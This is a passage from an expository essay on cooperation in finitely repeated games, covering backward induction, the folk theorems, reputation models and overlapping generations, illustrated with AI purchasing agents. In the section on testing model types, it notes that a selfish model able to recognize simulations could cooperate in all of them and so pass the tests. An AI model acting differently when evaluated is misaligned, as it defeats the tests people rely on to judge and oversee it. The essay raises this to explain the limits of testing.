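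If B has received nothing, it knows of no date, expects to go on trading, and cooperates until A cheats. If A has sent the date and heard nothing back, either the date got lost (10 percent) or B's confirmation did (9 percent), so A thinks it slightly more likely that B is unaware. A therefore cooperates until the last Monday, when it cheats. If B has received the date but no answer to its confirmation, it knows that A will cheat on the last Monday whether or not the confirmation arrived, so B cheats on the last two. In general, each agent cheats on as many final Mondays as there are messages it knows were sent. An agent that expects its partner to do the same can't gain by starting to cheat earlier or later. For example, on the second-last Monday, an A that has heard nothing expects 4.7 points from the two remaining Mondays if it cooperates once more, and 4.1 if it doesn't.

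Both agents know the date as soon as the first message arrives. Each further message adds a layer of knowledge and removes one Monday of cooperation. Ten messages go out on average, so the agents would cooperate on about 990 of a thousand Mondays. With only ten Mondays, the chain is long enough in about 39 percent of cases that the agents defect from the first one. The date would become common knowledge only if the chain went on forever, and the agents would then defect from the first Monday, however many there were.

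*Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known* (Neyman, 1999) shows that a very small gap in the players' knowledge can sustain cooperation. The number of rounds, *T*, is random, but the players always know it to within a fixed margin *K*, and it deviates from its expected value by only an exponentially small amount. With probability 1 − ε they know *T* exactly, and this knowledge is "mutual of order ε*T*", so "everyone knows that everyone knows" holds for ε*T* layers. With ε at 1 percent and a thousand rounds, the players know the exact length 99 percent of the time, ten layers deep. Neyman proves that equilibria of such a game can come close to any outcome the payoffs allow, provided each player gets at least its minmax payoff. One such outcome is cooperation in nearly every round, for almost 3 points each.

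Ten layers of knowledge aren't enough for the induction to get from round 1,000 back to round one. The rare cases in which somebody is unsure of the length have the same role as the unaware B in the message example. They give a player who knows the length a reason to cooperate, which gives a reason to another player who isn't certain what the first one knows, and so on through the layers. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, a margin of plus or minus one round is already enough for cooperation. But if the length *T* is common knowledge, the players defect in every round even if they can coordinate their strategies through random signals.

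The theorem establishes only that some very small departures from common knowledge allow cooperation in long games. Salmi's paper includes a simpler case that shows how many rounds of cooperation a given amount of doubt saves. Both players have the same end date, and each independently learns it with a probability of, say, 90 percent and otherwise learns nothing. Grim trigger up to the last round no longer works for a player who knows the date, because its partner will probably defect in the last round anyway. In Salmi's solution, informed players start defecting at random shortly before the end. A partner that is still cooperating late in the game is then more likely to be uninformed, so it is more worthwhile to keep cooperating with it.

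In the equilibrium this method gives for a long game with the standard payoffs, the partner is certain to cooperate through the fifth round before the last. The chance that it is still cooperating then falls each round, to 57, 39, 24, 16 and, in the last round, 10 percent, which is the chance that it never learned the date. These chances make an informed player indifferent between cooperating and defecting in each of the four rounds before the last. For example, if it reaches the second-last round without a defection, it expects 4.63 points from there on whichever move it makes. This indifference is also a weakness of the equilibrium, because the players have to randomize in exact proportions but gain nothing by doing so.

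The random defection begins four rounds before the last if the chance that a player missed the date is 10 percent, ten rounds before if it is 1 percent, and fifteen rounds before if it is 0.1 percent. These numbers don't grow with the length of the game, so a slight doubt protects cooperation for most of a thousand-round game but hardly any of a ten-round one. Salmi suggests that organizations facing a breakup may therefore do better to tell each worker about it privately than to announce it to everyone, even when each worker can guess fairly well what the others have heard.

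## When the one-round game has more than one equilibrium

Cooperation can survive even when the last round is common knowledge, if that round has more than one equilibrium. Unraveling in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the last round having only one equilibrium. If there are two and one is better, the players can choose between them based on how they treated each other in earlier rounds.

Here is a game with three moves, C, D and E:

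| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays E** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both play D, a player who switches gets 0 instead of 1. If both play E, a player who switches gets 0 instead of 3. Both pairs are therefore equilibria. Mutual cooperation is not, because D earns 5 against a cooperator. (In a third equilibrium, both players randomize between D and E and get 0.75 on average.)

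Now let the players meet exactly twice. They plan to play C in round one, and then E in round two if both of them did so and D if anyone didn't. Neither has a reason to depart from the plan in round two, since each ending is an equilibrium. Seen from round one, the plan adds 3 to the cell where both cooperate and 1 to every other cell:

| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays C** | 7, 7 | 1, 6 | 1, 1 |
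| **A plays D** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A plays E** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Against a cooperator, A now gets 4 + 3 = 7 by cooperating and 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting. So cooperation in round one is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though both players know when the game ends. With ten rounds, they can cooperate for nine and play E in the tenth, switching to D for good if either player deviates. Each then gets 39 points, compared with 40 for cooperating in all ten rounds.

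### The theorems of Benoit and Krishna

If defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, one round of E would be too small a reward, because 7 + 1 is more than 4 + 3. Two rounds would be enough, since 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. The players can offset a larger temptation by adding rounds of E at the end, though each player earns 1 point less in each of those rounds than they would from C. A longer game doesn't need more rounds of E, so the lost points hardly matter over a thousand rounds.

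Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a general theorem on this principle in *Finitely Repeated Games*. The theorem requires each player to have at least two stage-game equilibria that give it different payoffs. It also requires the set of achievable average payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which for two players means that the payoffs don't all lie on one line. If both conditions hold and the game is long enough, subgame-perfect equilibria can come as close as one likes to any achievable average payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff. Theorists call such results *folk theorems* because the first was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

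The proof divides the game into a long main part and a short ending. In the ending, the players cycle through each player's favorite equilibrium. If someone deviates shortly before the ending, they instead play the deviator's worst equilibrium for long enough to wipe out the gain. If someone deviates earlier, the others hold the deviator to its minmax for a number of rounds, which may lower their own payoffs, and then move to a path that rewards them for doing so. The dimension condition makes this possible because it lets the players reward a punisher without also rewarding the deviator. In a later synthesis, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) show that two-player games need only the condition on equilibrium payoffs.

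The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as good ones. In the three-move game, suppose A plays D against B's C on the first seven of ten Mondays, both play C on the next two, and both play E on the last. If either agent departs from this plan, both play D for the rest of the game. A gets 46 points and B gets 11. B accepts this because it would get only 10 by refusing at the start.

Friedman (1985) showed in *Cooperative equilibria in finite horizon noncooperative supergames* that trigger strategies can form an equilibrium of a finitely repeated game if the one-round game has several equilibria that meet certain conditions. The ten-round plan with 39 points each is a trigger strategy.

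A weaker condition is enough if empty threats are allowed. Benoit and Krishna (1987), in *Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games*, proved a version for Nash equilibria. It requires only that each player have a stage-game equilibrium that gives it more than its minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma fails to meet even this condition, because each player's equilibrium payoff equals its minmax payoff. Modica's game with the extra move "punish" meets it.

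In their 1998 synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game", and consider only whether the end-game has several equilibria that differ enough to serve as a threat. A random ending helps for the same reason the move E does. When the continuation probability is high, continuing to cooperate and defecting forever are both equilibria after any round. Without a second equilibrium, even an endless game unravels, as on the steep hazard schedule. In one of their examples, the continuation probability falls gradually toward 1/2, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3. If a lone defector gets 5, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, but if a lone defector gets 4 and the probability falls slowly enough, the players can sustain any achievable payoffs above the minmax.

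### How many players need a choice

Extra equilibria don't help sustain cooperation if each agent gets the same score in all of them. Two purchasing agents with two equally profitable ways of cheating would have more equilibria to choose from on the last Monday, but each agent would get 1 point in every one.

However, not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs of its own. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) describes a three-player game in which the first two players get 2 in every equilibrium, while the third gets either 2 or 3. The others can get the third player to make a move it would otherwise avoid by promising it the better equilibrium at the end. While it makes that move, the other two are in effect playing a different game, in which the second player's equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2. The threat of that lower payoff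 can make the second player choose a move it would otherwise avoid, which lowers the first player's payoff to 0. Because each step takes additional rounds, the second player can face different equilibrium payoffs without discounting only if the game has at least 5 rounds, and the first player only if it has at least 19.

Smith calls this condition *recursively distinct Nash payoffs* and proves that it is necessary as well as sufficient. If the chain doesn't reach some player, that player gets its one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. The single-equilibrium result for the prisoner's dilemma is the special case in which the chain can't start.

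Smith's theorem is correct, but its proof and a related remark contain errors. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on “Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem”*, found that the strategies in the proof can fail when two players have identical interests. In his counterexample, a player averages 1.5 by following the prescribed strategy, but can get close to 1.6 by repeatedly provoking its own punishment and playing a best reply during it. He then proved the theorem another way. Smith also remarks that the same condition is necessary for the Nash version, but Modica's game is a counterexample because its stage game has only one equilibrium.

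### Agreeing on the punishment and carrying it out

The plan with E and D works only if both players agree on which ending follows each history. If one plays E and the other D in the last round, both get 0. A player does better with D only if it thinks the other will play D with probability above 3/4. So if A defects, B must be fairly sure that A will play D in the last round as part of A's own punishment. If B thinks there is even a 30 percent chance that A will play E, B should play E too, and the punishment fails.

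The agents may also disagree or be unsure about what happened, for example when good parts arrive damaged. Suppose both agents see the same inspection report, which is wrong 10 percent of the time whether or not anyone cheated. In the two-round game, cooperating then earns 6.8 on average and defecting earns 6.2, so the plan still works, although honest agents punish each other in one case out of ten. If the report is wrong more than a quarter of the time, defecting earns more.

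Ambiguous evidence can be a bigger obstacle to cooperation when there are more players. Hörner and Renault (2023), in *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring*, construct a three-player game with two equilibrium payoffs, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The game meets Benoit and Krishna's conditions, so almost any payoff is possible if the players see each other's moves. If they see only an ambiguous public signal, their payoffs are always mixtures of those two, even in a very long game. Any ending that punishes the third player rewards the other two, so no ending deters everyone who might have deviated. Hörner and Renault prove a folk theorem for noisy signals, but it requires a stronger condition on the equilibria. With two players, there must be at least three equilibria whose payoffs don't lie on a line.

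Even when the facts are clear, the players may not want to punish. After a defection in the three-move game, they are supposed to play D for 1 point each, although E would give them 3 each. If they can talk before round two, either can suggest ignoring the defection and playing E, and both gain 2 points by agreeing. But if A foresees this, defecting in round one earns it 5 + 3 = 8 points instead of the 7 it gets by cooperating. The plan collapses because round two now adds 3 points whatever the players do in round one. The best they can do is play E twice for 6 points each, which is 1 point less than each would get if they were unwilling to forgive.

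Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this problem, because it only requires that neither player would gain by departing from the punishment alone. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied equilibria that remain stable when the players can renegotiate together. As the game gets longer, the average payoffs from such equilibria approach either a single point or a connected part of the efficient frontier, where neither player can gain without the other losing. In the three-move game, they approach a single point. Players who always move on to the best remaining equilibrium play E in every round and average 3.

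Two agents that can agree on a plan by talking can therefore also agree to abandon it. An agent's threat to punish is more convincing when its deployer has fixed the punishment in its instructions and given it no authority to renegotiate.

A punishment that benefits the victim avoids the difficulty. Benoît and Krishna (1998) suggest that two players in a prisoner's dilemma could put points into a joint account at the start and divide them at the end. Each names a division, and they get the points only if both name the same one. With the standard payoffs, suppose each puts in 3 points. If nobody has cheated, they split the 6 points equally. If A has cheated, B gets 5.5 and A gets 0.5. A would gain 2 points by cheating in the last round but lose 2.5 in the split. A accepts the bad split because it would get nothing by naming another one, and B has no reason to forgive A because an equal split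 would give B 2.5 points less.

### Two cases for AI agents

An orderly handover could give two AI agents a similar choice. Suppose the purchasing agents swap parts on nine Mondays, with the standard payoffs, and use the tenth to hand over their order records to the systems that will carry on the trade. The records are useful only if both agents deliver them in the same format. A neutral format is worth 3 points to each side. B's format is worth 4 to B and 0.5 to A, whose side has to convert everything, and A's format is worth 4 to A and 0.5 to B. Each agent does best by matching the other's format, so it is an equilibrium for both to use any one of the three.

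The agents can agree to use the neutral format unless exactly one of them has cheated, in which case they use the format of the one that did not cheat. If A sends rejects on the ninth Monday, it gains 2 points then and loses 2.5 on the tenth. B would lose a point by forgiving A. The arrangement depends on the agents needing to use the same format. If a complete set of records in the neutral format were worth preparing whatever the other side did, the handover would have only one equilibrium and could not serve as a threat. The arrangement also depends on A still counting the handover as part of its own payoff.

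Pure price cutting offers no such choice. Let two sales agents offer the same product, which costs each of them $1.00, to 100 customers who buy from whoever is cheaper and will pay up to $2.00. If both charge the same price above cost, each can take all the customers by charging slightly less. The only equilibrium is to sell at cost for no profit. With a known last day, high prices therefore unravel back to the first. (Cooperation here would mean collusion, so the customers gain from the unraveling.)

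This conclusion is fragile because it assumes that prices can be any fraction of a cent. If they have to be whole cents, charging $1.01 on the last day is also an equilibrium. It earns each seller 50 cents, and undercutting it means selling at cost. The threat of losing those 50 cents can support a price of $1.02 the day before, the combined profits of those two days can support $1.04 the day before that, and the markup can double with each earlier day. On the eighth day from the end, counting the last day, the agents can charge the full $2.00. The punishment for any departure is to sell at cost from then on. This punishment is weak, because a seller loses nothing by charging a cent more, and both would gain by forgiving the departure. Even so, under the exact theory, a difference of 50 cents on the last day is enough to allow each seller a $50 profit on the first. The 1998 synthesis similarly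 shows that firms choosing how much to produce can sustain almost any profits in a long enough game if they have a penny to split at the end.

A prisoner's dilemma can also gain a second equilibrium during play. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, consider players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of mutual cooperation takes 0.25 off the 5 points a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. After nine rounds, defecting is worth 2.75 points and cooperating is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the tenth round. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, and the players can use it as a threat from the first round on. In an eight-round game, defecting would still be worth 3.25 in the last round, and cooperation would unravel as before.

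## When a player may be of a cooperative type

The plans in the last section require a stage game with a second equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, but a small doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation instead. Suppose it is common knowledge that the tenth Monday is the last, but A isn't certain that B would cheat even then. B's developer may have trained it to send good parts for as long as it receives them. A player's *type* is its aims or the fixed rule it follows. If A thinks B may be of a cooperative type, even a selfish B has a reason to act like one. Four economists showed in 1982 that this can keep selfish players cooperating for most of a long game. They also applied the idea to a puzzle about deterrence, where it is easier to follow.

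### The chain-store paradox

In the chain-store game from the first section, the competitors in the twenty markets decide one after another, and each sees what happened before. The payoffs below follow the model in Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, with numbers filled in:

| | Store gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 0 | 0.5 |
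| Competitor enters, store fights | −1 | −0.5 |

The store has no reason to fight in the twentieth market and, by backward induction, no reason to fight in any earlier one. Every competitor therefore enters, and the store earns zero points. But if it fought the first five entrants and this scared off the other fifteen, it would earn 25 points.

Selten (1974; journal version 1978), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behavior and game theory, and linked it to the same difficulty in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. He thought explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how strange the competitors' beliefs are, since even after nineteen fights in a row, the twentieth competitor remains completely confident that the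 store will share.

### Competitors who aren't sure

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what the competitors know. Suppose the competitors think there is a 10 percent chance that the store is "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. The store knows its own type. A competitor gains 0.5 if the store shares and loses 0.5 if it fights, so it enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/2.

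In the last market, a weak store shares with a competitor that enters. The last competitor therefore stays out only if it thinks the probability that the store is strong is above 1/2.

In the second-last market, a weak store might fight in order to look strong. Suppose the competitors still think the store is probably weak. If a weak store always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would gain nothing by fighting. If a weak store never fought, the last competitor would conclude from a fight that the store was strong, so a weak store could keep it out by fighting. In equilibrium, a weak store therefore fights with a probability between 0 and 1 that leaves the last competitor indifferent about entering after a fight. The last competitor is indifferent when it puts the chance of a strong store at 1/2.

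By *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that the store is strong after a fight equals the earlier chance that it is strong divided by the overall chance of a fight. For the result to be 1/2, the overall chance of a fight must be twice the earlier chance that the store is strong. The second-last competitor stays out if a fight is more likely than not, so it stays out if it puts the chance of a strong store above 1/4. Each step further back halves the threshold again, to 1/8 in the third-last market and 1/16 in the fourth-last.

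Since 10 percent lies between 1/16 and 1/8, the competitors stay out of the first seventeen markets, and the third-last competitor enters. A weak store fights it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 40 percent. If the store fights, the chance that it is strong rises to 10/40, or 25 percent. The second-last competitor is then indifferent and stays out half the time. A weak store that fights therefore loses 1 point for an even chance of gaining 2, which makes the fight just worthwhile. If the store shares even once, everyone knows it is weak, and all later competitors enter. This last stretch, in which the players choose at random, is called the *mixing phase*.

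A weak store gets 34 points this way, instead of none. If the chance of a strong store is a hundred times smaller, at one in a thousand, competitors still stay out while ten or more markets remain, so only the last nine markets are open to entry, instead of the last three.

Deterrence lasts until near the end because, while many markets remain, a weak store loses more by sharing than by fighting. Fighting loses it 1 point once, whereas sharing reveals that it is weak and loses it 2 points in every later market that competitors would otherwise have stayed out of. A weak store would therefore certainly fight, and competitors know this, so none of them enters. With few markets left, future income is too small to justify fighting with certainty. An impatient store gives in much sooner. With the payoffs above, a weak store that values each market at less than a third of the one before shares as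 soon as anyone enters.

Kreps and Wilson concede that reputation is powerful in their model because they made it fragile, so that a single act of sharing the market destroys it. They also show that reputation can be expensive when both sides have one. Suppose the same competitor returns for every market, and the store thinks this competitor may be a type that enters even if the store fights. Then neither side wants to be the first to give in. Each chooses at random between giving in and continuing for another round, and both lose money while the fight lasts.

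### Doubt about what others know

In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the store always loses by fighting, but the competitors allow a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every entrant. Suppose every competitor can earn at least 0.75 elsewhere, compared with 1 in a shared market and 0 in a contested one. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/4. By Bayes' rule, each fight therefore multiplies the believed chance of the fixed rule by more than four. If that chance starts at one in a thousand, there can be at most four fights, because a fifth would push it above 1. A store that always fights therefore meets at most four entrants, however many markets it has. If the chance starts at one in a million, the store meets at most nine.

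Milgrom and Roberts also found that a store will pay more for its reputation when it has more markets left to use that reputation in and a shorter wait between them. A reputation therefore becomes less valuable as an announced end date approaches.

The store can keep a competitor out even when all its competitors know its type, as long as the type isn't common knowledge. In another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, a store faces two competitors. The first knows that the store would rather share. The second either knows this too or thinks the store may be a born fighter, and the store considers the two cases equally likely. A fight costs the store 0.2, and keeping the second competitor out is worth 1. If the store shares with the first competitor, it reveals its type and gets nothing in either market. If it fights, it loses 0.2 but has an even chance of keeping the second one out, for an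 average gain of 0.3. It would therefore fight, so the first competitor stays out. This happens even when all three firms know that the store would rather share, because the store doesn't know that the second competitor knows it.

### Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applied the same idea to cooperation. Its cooperative type plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

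Start with two rounds and the standard payoffs. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. A will defect in round two in any case, so it only has to decide about round one:

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always defects | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates, then defects** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7*p* |
| **A defects twice** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4*p* |

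Cooperating first is at least as good for A as defecting if 1 + 7*p* ≥ 2 + 4*p*, which means *p* is at least 1/3. By cooperating, A risks 1 point for a chance to gain 2.

In a longer game, a much smaller chance is enough, because a selfish B can do better than always defecting. If B makes a move that tit-for-tat wouldn't make, A knows that B is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, B would lose more from this than it could gain by cheating once, so a selfish B plays exactly like tit-for-tat. A then faces tit-for-tat whatever B's type is, and usually does best to cooperate. The argument works even if everyone knows that A is selfish.

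Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. With the standard payoffs, their formula guarantees cooperation while more than 63 rounds remain if the chance of tit-for-tat is 10 percent, and while more than 603 remain if it is 1 percent. This holds in every equilibrium except those where another equilibrium would be better for one player and no worse for the other. They note that the formula is far too cautious. In one case where B is certain to play tit-for-tat, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although A should defect only in the last one.

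The unusual player's effect depends on whether it follows a rule or merely likes cooperation. Suppose B may enjoy mutual cooperation, so that it would rather get 3 points from cooperating than cheat a partner who cooperates. If everyone knows that A is selfish, A will defect in the last round, and B, whatever its type, will defect too because it prefers 1 point to 0. Earlier play doesn't change the last round, so cooperation unravels. If each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperation, the two can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect throughout. Even two players who certainly enjoy cooperation will cooperate in the last round only if each expects the other to. Training an agent to like good outcomes for both sides therefore protects cooperation less reliably than training it to return good parts for good parts.

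### How many final rounds are at risk

A proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) leads to a simpler limit. Suppose each player has probability *p* of being a cooperative type, which plays grim trigger, and is otherwise selfish. Suppose also that nobody has defected yet and that *n* rounds remain, including the current one.

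If a selfish A defects now, it gets at most 5 points in this round. It has also shown that it is selfish, so both players defect in the other *n* − 1 rounds, for 1 point each. A's total is at most

5 + (*n* − 1) = *n* + 4.

Alternatively, A can cooperate until B defects and defect from then on. If B is the cooperative type, both cooperate to the end, and A gets 3*n*. If B is selfish, the worst that can happen to A is that B cheats right now. A then gets 0 in this round and 1 in each later round, for a total of *n* − 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, A gets at least

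*p* × 3*n* + (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1) = *n* − 1 + *p*(2*n* + 1).

Here *n* − 1 is the payoff A is guaranteed, and 2*n* + 1 is how much more it gets if B is cooperative. The cooperative type never defects first, so a history of unbroken cooperation cannot lower the probability that B is cooperative. That probability is therefore still at least *p* late in the game.

Cooperating is certainly better if *n* − 1 + *p*(2*n* + 1) is more than *n* + 4. This simplifies to *p*(2*n* + 1) > 5, or

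*n* > (5/*p* − 1)/2.

Neither player defects first while *n* is above this number. If *p* is 10 percent, the number is 24.5, so a first defection can come only in the last 24 rounds. If *p* is 1 percent, it can come only in the last 249. These limits don't depend on the total length of the game. In a game of a thousand rounds, the players are sure to cooperate in the first 976 if *p* is 10 percent and in the first 751 if it is 1 percent. In a game of ten rounds, *p* has to be above 5/21, or about 24 percent, to guarantee cooperation even in the first round.

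The limit rules out defection before a certain round, but defection may actually start much later, because the calculation assumes the best case for a player that cheats (a partner who is certain to cooperate) and the worst case for a player that doesn't. Salmi's equilibrium, from the section on uncertain endings, illustrates the difference. In that model, a player who never learned the end date cooperates to the end unless cheated, just as the cooperative type does here, so the same solution applies. With *p* at 10 percent, selfish players begin to defect only four rounds before the last.

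### Other types, other outcomes

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by choosing the unusual type cleverly, and Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this is very nearly true. Kreps and Wilson added that game theory does not help the theorist choose the type.

Suppose the unusual type follows an uneven pattern instead of always cooperating. In odd rounds A defects while B cooperates, and in even rounds both cooperate. If either player departs from the pattern, the unusual type defects from then on. The pattern gives A an average of 4 points a round and B 1.5. If each player has a 10 percent chance of being this type, a selfish B follows the pattern until about a hundred rounds before the end. The calculation is the same as before, except that following the pattern with a partner of the unusual type earns B about 1.5*n* instead of 3*n*. Over a thousand rounds, the same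 10 percent chance can support equal cooperation or steady exploitation, depending on what the players think the unusual type would do.

In general, however small the chance of the unusual type, a long enough game can in this way produce average payoffs arbitrarily close to any achievable payoffs that are better for every player than an equilibrium of the stage game. For two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin also get arbitrarily close to any achievable payoffs above the minmax. This takes a more elaborate type, which remembers who deviated shortly before the end and punishes that player in the last rounds, when a selfish player would no longer do so. Like the second equilibrium of the stage game in the previous section, the unusual type makes the end of the game depend on what happened earlier.

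The theorem makes the 1982 result much less useful as a prediction, because one has to know which types the players believe in to use it. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can still argue for or against an outcome by asking how plausible the type behind it is. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are simple rules that a developer might well train into an agent, whereas a rule under which B tolerates being cheated every other week is harder to explain. Milgrom and Roberts proposed looking for types whose presence leads to behavior that doesn't refute them. This wouldn't exclude the uneven pattern, because selfish players who imitate the type behind it don't refute that type either.

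### Types that can be tested

For AI models, evidence can partly settle which types to believe in. A chain store reaches its last market only once, so nobody can find out beforehand what it will do there. But all instances of an AI model run on the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A manufacturer could run its trading partner's model through a hundred simulated ten-week trades and see what it does in the tenth week. It could also ask other firms how the model behaved when their contracts with it ended. Asking other firms only helps if contracts end at different times. If they all run until the model's retirement, every firm's last Monday falls in the same week, and no firm can learn from another's in time.

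Suppose the tests show that B's model keeps sending good parts in the tenth week unless its partner has cheated. A selfish A then does best to cheat only in the tenth week. Without the tests, even a 10 percent chance that B is cooperative would not guarantee cooperation in any of the ten weeks. If both models are cooperative, they cooperate in all ten.

But tests can also reveal that a model cheats in the last week. Suppose two selfish agents each think there is a 30 percent chance that the other is cooperative. By the formula above, they are sure to cooperate on at least the first three Mondays. If tests then show that both would cheat on the last Monday, and this becomes common knowledge, the original induction applies and they cheat from the first Monday, which leaves both worse off than when neither knew the other's type.

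Such a discovery destroys more cooperation if the exposed model adapts to it. Suppose the model's training makes it cooperate for nine weeks and cheat in the tenth, whatever its partner has found out. The partner then does best to cheat from the ninth week on, so the two cooperate for eight weeks. Cooperation unravels further only if the model, or the deployer who writes its instructions, anticipates this and starts cheating in the eighth week.

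A model may also have no single type. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two instances with the same instructions can act differently. If a model cooperates in half of its simulated last weeks, *p* is about 1/2, but the players still can't know what the next instance will do, so they have the doubt that the 1982 argument requires. At that value of *p*, cooperation is at risk only in the last four rounds, provided that the instances that cooperate at the end also follow the grim-trigger rule before it.

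A test is informative only if a selfish model would act differently from a cooperative one. Suppose a selfish model cooperates in one simulated last week out of ten. Starting from a 10 percent chance that the model is cooperative, one cooperative result raises the chance to 53 percent, and two raise it to 92 percent. But if the selfish model can recognize a simulation, it can cooperate in all of them without losing anything, and the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests it passes. Cooperation in real last weeks is harder to fake, because a selfish model gives up 2 points each time it cooperates with a partner who does the same. But records of those weeks cover only agents that worked under other deployers' instructions. B's deployer may have told it to maximize this year's savings, and A can't see that in the weights.

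A test result can also go out of date when a new version replaces the model, and a partner then has to test again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Part of that difference may be due to size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Four of Anthropic's larger models all fell between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, so the developer's name can be informative when a model is too new to have a record. These rates cover whole games, and a later section reports how differently the models act in the last round.

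## Incentives that outlast the retiring player

A manufacturer keeps buying parts after it replaces its purchasing agent. If a successor takes over the trade, the last Monday is final only for the retiring agent, and what happens that day can still affect everyone who stays. An organization can use this to keep its members cooperating even though they all know exactly when they will leave.

### Ten members, one leaving each period

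Imagine an organization with ten members and no planned end. Each member stays for ten periods, and after every period the longest-serving member leaves and a new one joins. In each period, every member chooses whether to contribute to a common task. A contribution takes 2 points from the contributor and gives 1 point to each of the ten members, including the contributor, who ends up 1 point worse off. If there were only one period, nobody would contribute, although each member would get 10 − 2 = 8 points if everyone did.

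Suppose the members expect everyone except the one about to leave to contribute, and all stop contributing permanently if anyone else shirks. With nine contributions a period, each contributor gets 9 − 2 = 7 points and the departing member gets 9.

A member with two periods left could shirk now and get 8 points instead of 7, but it would lose 9 points in the next period, when it would otherwise have received nine contributions without making one. Members with more time left would lose more. The others' threat to stop contributing is credible because a member who expects no contributions from the others has no reason to make one.

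Each member gets 9 × 7 + 9 = 72 points over its ten periods, compared with 80 if departing members contributed too. If all ten joined and left together, cooperation would unravel and they would get nothing.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, proposed overlapping careers as a theory of long-lived organizations and showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. The example suggests that this is because new members have more to lose by shirking. A new member who shirks risks 65 points (7 in each of eight later periods and 9 in the last), while a member with two periods left risks only 9, so the new member will do a much harder task before shirking becomes worthwhile.

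Cooperation would unravel in the same way if the organization itself had a known last period. A random end does much less harm. Suppose the organization has only a one-in-eight chance of surviving each period. A member with two periods left who shirks gains 1 point and loses 9/8 of a point on average. Members with more time left lose slightly more than 1 point, so they too do better by contributing.

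### Two agents with different retirement dates

The same arrangement works for two purchasing agents with the standard payoffs. Suppose each agent serves for 20 Mondays and the two manufacturers take turns replacing theirs, with one replacement every ten Mondays. Every agent then spends its first ten Mondays with an older partner and its last ten with a younger one. Both agents always cooperate, except that the older agent sends rejects on its last Monday while the younger one still sends good parts. If any agent departs from this plan, all current and future agents on both sides defect from then on.

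An agent gets 3 points on 18 Mondays, 0 on its older partner's last Monday and 5 on its own last Monday, for a total of 59, which is 1 less than if everyone always cooperated. On its second-last Monday, it can expect 3 + 5 = 8 points if it cooperates and 5 + 1 = 6 if it doesn't. On its older partner's last Monday, a younger agent gives up 1 point by sending good parts, since the partner is certain to cheat. In return, it can expect 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points from its next partner instead of 10. So two selfish agents can cooperate even though every retirement date is common knowledge and the stage game has only one equilibrium.

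The new partner has to see the trading record from before it arrived. Otherwise, the younger agent can refuse to cooperate on the older one's last Monday without anyone punishing it later.

The retirement dates also have to differ. If both manufacturers use the same model, both agents retire on the same day. If the agents care only about the points they earn during their own service, cooperation unravels from that day back to their first Monday, no matter how long their successors keep trading.

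### What the theorems require

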